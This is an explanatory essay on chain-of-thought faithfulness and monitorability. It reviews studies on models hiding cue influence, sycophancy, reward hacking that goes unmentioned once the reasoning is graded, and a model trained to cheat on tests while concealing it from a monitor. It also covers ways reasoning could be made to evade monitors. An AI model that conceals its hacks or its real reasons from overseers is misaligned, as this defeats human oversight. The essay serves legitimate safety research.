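DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same base model, so the difference in how often they acknowledged the professor cue, 59% for R1 and 7% for V3, comes from post-training. But even the reasoning models usually failed to mention most of the cues, and almost none of the models acknowledged changing their answers in response to "Are you sure?", a kind of pressure that often makes tuned models abandon correct answers.

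A model can also credit a cue that made no difference. When Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the professor had influenced its answer, the professor had changed the answer only 24% of the time. For R1 the figure was 63%. Gemini's 68% in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks, though both models still did better than if they had credited the professor at random. The reasoning models also wrote more, often two to five times as much, which gave them more chances to mention the cue.

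Fine-tuning can pass on the habit of acknowledging what influenced an answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the original Llama model. The fine-tuned model acknowledged the black square only 9% of the time. Chua and Evans also told the ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning, but this did not significantly improve their acknowledgment rates.

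### What a rater can reward

In RLHF, the raters and the reward model see only the text of a response. Suppose a model could write "91 = 7 × 13, so 91 is not prime" either because it had found the factors or because a friend had said so. The two responses would be identical and get the same reward, so training would not directly favour the faithful one.

Ratings can still favour unfaithful reasoning indirectly if an honest account reads worse. A reward model has no record of whether a cue changed the answer, so it might score a mention of the cue as confusion or invention. Chua and Evans tested this with pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, only one of which acknowledged the cue. They had no access to the reward models that companies use, so they asked GPT-4o to rate each response from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for following the user's instructions.

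In the paper's text, the unfaithful response won between 63% of the time (for Gemini's responses) and 71% (for QwQ's). The paper's table of results by cue gives higher figures, from 65% to 100%. QwQ's overall rate of 71% is below its lowest rate for any cue, 84%, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same comparisons. They may treat ties differently. Some samples were also tiny, with margins of error of up to 39 points. All the figures show the unfaithful response winning more often than not, but none is a reliable estimate of how often.

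Two of the cues also came with a request not to be biased by them, so a response that admitted bias also admitted breaking an instruction. The professor cue had no such request, and the unfaithful response still won 74–84% of the time. A real reward model might behave differently, but a rater would understandably dislike a response that describes one answer as more convincing and then gives another out of respect for a professor.

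A reward for correct final answers would be the same for both responses in each pair. This may help explain why R1, whose training relied mainly on such rewards, acknowledged cues more often. Mentioning the professor may even help a model weigh the professor's opinion against other evidence. But Chua and Evans did not train any models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Grading the reasoning trace

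Developers can keep the reasoning trace out of the reward so that the model has no incentive to make it look good. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run without this precaution. The researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to it fell by 61%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that including the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

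The damage may not always be this large. OpenAI accidentally gave the models grading some of its reinforcement learning runs access to the reasoning traces, but judged that this was unlikely to have done substantial harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Training can still put some pressure on the reasoning trace when the grader doesn't see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the final response. Training that makes responses score higher with a reward model may also change the reasoning that precedes them.

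### Rewarding steps that affect the answer

Some researchers have tried to reward faithfulness directly by testing whether the answer depends on the written steps. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, do this by shuffling the steps. Their score is

F = log-probability of the answer after the original steps − average log-probability after shuffled steps

where both terms are averages per token of the answer. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the original steps and 0.3 after shuffled ones, F is log 3, or about 1.1. If shuffling makes no difference, F is 0. During training, the program ranks the correct responses to each question by F and adds a bonus for the higher ones and a penalty for the lower ones. Incorrect responses get neither.

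The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle and compared CRoS with four earlier rewards. Two of these delete steps and measure the effect on the answer. The third inserts mistakes, and the fourth checks whether another model can derive the answer from the reasoning. The table gives percentages. The reasoning score is pass@k averaged over several values of k, counting an attempt only if its answer is correct and another model judges its reasoning correct. To measure acknowledgement, they used hints from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which work like Chua and Evans's cues.

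| Reward | Accuracy on new puzzles | Reasoning score | Acknowledges an influential hint | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 37.0 | 39.2 | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| Correct answers only | 41.8 | 41.4 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
| Plus deleting steps, answer changes | 34.2 | 41.3 | 4.8 | 15.4 |
| Plus deleting steps, probability changes | 34.2 | 38.6 | 10.7 | 19.1 |
| Plus inserting mistakes | 43.0 | 41.2 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
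| Plus another model's derivation | 43.8 | 37.9 | 13.3 | 10.6 |
| Plus shuffling steps (CRoS) | 46.8 | 43.4 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised the reasoning score by about 2 points but slightly lowered the acknowledgement rate. Both changes are small, but they show that reasoning can improve without becoming more faithful.

The earlier rewards failed because models learned easier ways to earn them. A model could earn the two deletion rewards with reasoning that contained little useful information, because its answer was then partly a guess and likely to change whichever steps the program deleted. Under these rewards, the average length of the reasoning fell to 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 when only correct answers were rewarded, and only 27% and 30% of the traces explicitly derived the answer. The reward for inserted mistakes discouraged self-correction, because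 a model that corrects a mistake will keep its original answer. The share of traces with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. On one number puzzle, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

CRoS largely avoided these side effects, with an average length of 1,762 tokens, but it made the model more sycophantic and less willing to decline unanswerable questions. The higher acknowledgement rate may also be misleading if the sycophancy column gives the share of answers that hints changed. The CRoS-trained model did not mention the hint in 66% of such cases, and 66% of 21.8% is about 14% of all answers. The same calculation gives about 11% for the model trained only with the reward for correct answers and 8% for the starting model. These figures are rough because the columns average over different kinds of hint, but they suggest that unmentioned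 hints changed more answers after CRoS training than before it.

The score doesn't measure faithfulness directly, either. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates the probabilities, so F, like any other reward, depends only on the text. It could give a very high score to a neat derivation written to justify a hinted answer, and a low score to a faithful argument whose steps work in any order, such as a list of independent reasons. Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward makes the model rely more on its written reasoning, so a hint that affects the answer is more likely to appear there. This would explain both the higher acknowledgement rate and the sycophancy, but the score doesn't guarantee it.

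### Rewarding informative reasoning

A related approach rewards reasoning that helps a reader to predict the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample several pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt. For a pair with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ, the reward per token of output is

log π(oᵢ | prompt, zᵢ) − log(average over k of π(oᵢ | prompt, zₖ))

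Suppose there are two pairs of reasoning and output, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other pair's reasoning. The average is 0.45, so for a one-token output the reward is log(0.8/0.45), or about 0.58. If the output is equally likely after both, its reasoning contains no information specific to it, and the reward is 0.

A model could earn this reward with a private code, such as starting with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model when its output after a given piece of reasoning differs greatly from what the starting model would have produced after the same reasoning.

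They tested this first on GPT-OSS-120B, after training it to write shorter reasoning. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was. On a set of hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 during this training. The new reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

In a harder test, the researchers first trained a small model to write programs that pass visible tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor, another model that reads the reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9%. The method can therefore undo some of the concealment even when developers don't know what the model is hiding, although the monitor still missed most of the cheating in this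 test.

### How each stage of training matters

OpenAI's early results on how training affects the usefulness of reasoning to a monitor were reassuring. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that longer reasoning was more informative and that reinforcement learning, at the scale it examined, did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning traces showed, and that their control decreased with more post-training.

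Wang, Low and colleagues are less optimistic in another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, which lets a model leave out important steps, and how well models can control their written reasoning when told to, which could let a model disguise those steps.

Pretraining most directly affected the ability to reason without written steps. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, were better at this, and some architecture changes also helped. In contrast to the March finding, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that reasoning traces will become harder to monitor as models improve. In December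 2026, draganover's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with the ability to reason without written steps.

If this is right, post-training can't fully ensure that a model's written reasoning is faithful. A weaker model may have to write out its intermediate results to solve a problem, so its written reasoning shows something about how it reached the answer. A stronger model can solve the same problem without writing them out, so what it writes depends more on what its training rewarded.

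### When checking the steps is enough

The faithfulness of the written reasoning doesn't matter for a proof, because a reader can check the proof itself. Lean can verify a proof, and a reader can verify that 91 is divisible by 7, without knowing what led the model to write either.

Checking the reasoning also catches rationalisations of wrong answers. If a question has a definite answer and a cue leads the model to a wrong one, any complete argument for the wrong answer must contain a false premise or an invalid step. The response about the Hohokam, for example, contains a false claim about who built the temple mounds. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained with inserted mistakes sometimes derived the right mathematical expression and then gave it a wrong value that matched the hint. A reader could find that error with a calculator, without knowing about the hint.

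The reasoning has to be complete and readable for a reader to find a flaw in it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties coverage and legibility, and measures them separately from faithfulness. The reader also needs skill and time, which the evaluators in the experiments on misleading answers often lacked.

Many answers are not deductions, however. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two job applicants and hints at a preference. The model recommends the preferred applicant and gives four reasons, all true and relevant. It might have given four equally good reasons for the other applicant if the hint had favored that one. Checking the reasons would not reveal this, so the manager would have to ask again with the hint removed or reversed.

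Checking one answer is also weak evidence of how the model will behave next time. A reader who uses the factors of 91 to confirm that it isn't prime still doesn't know whether the model will look for factors when the friend is wrong about the next number.
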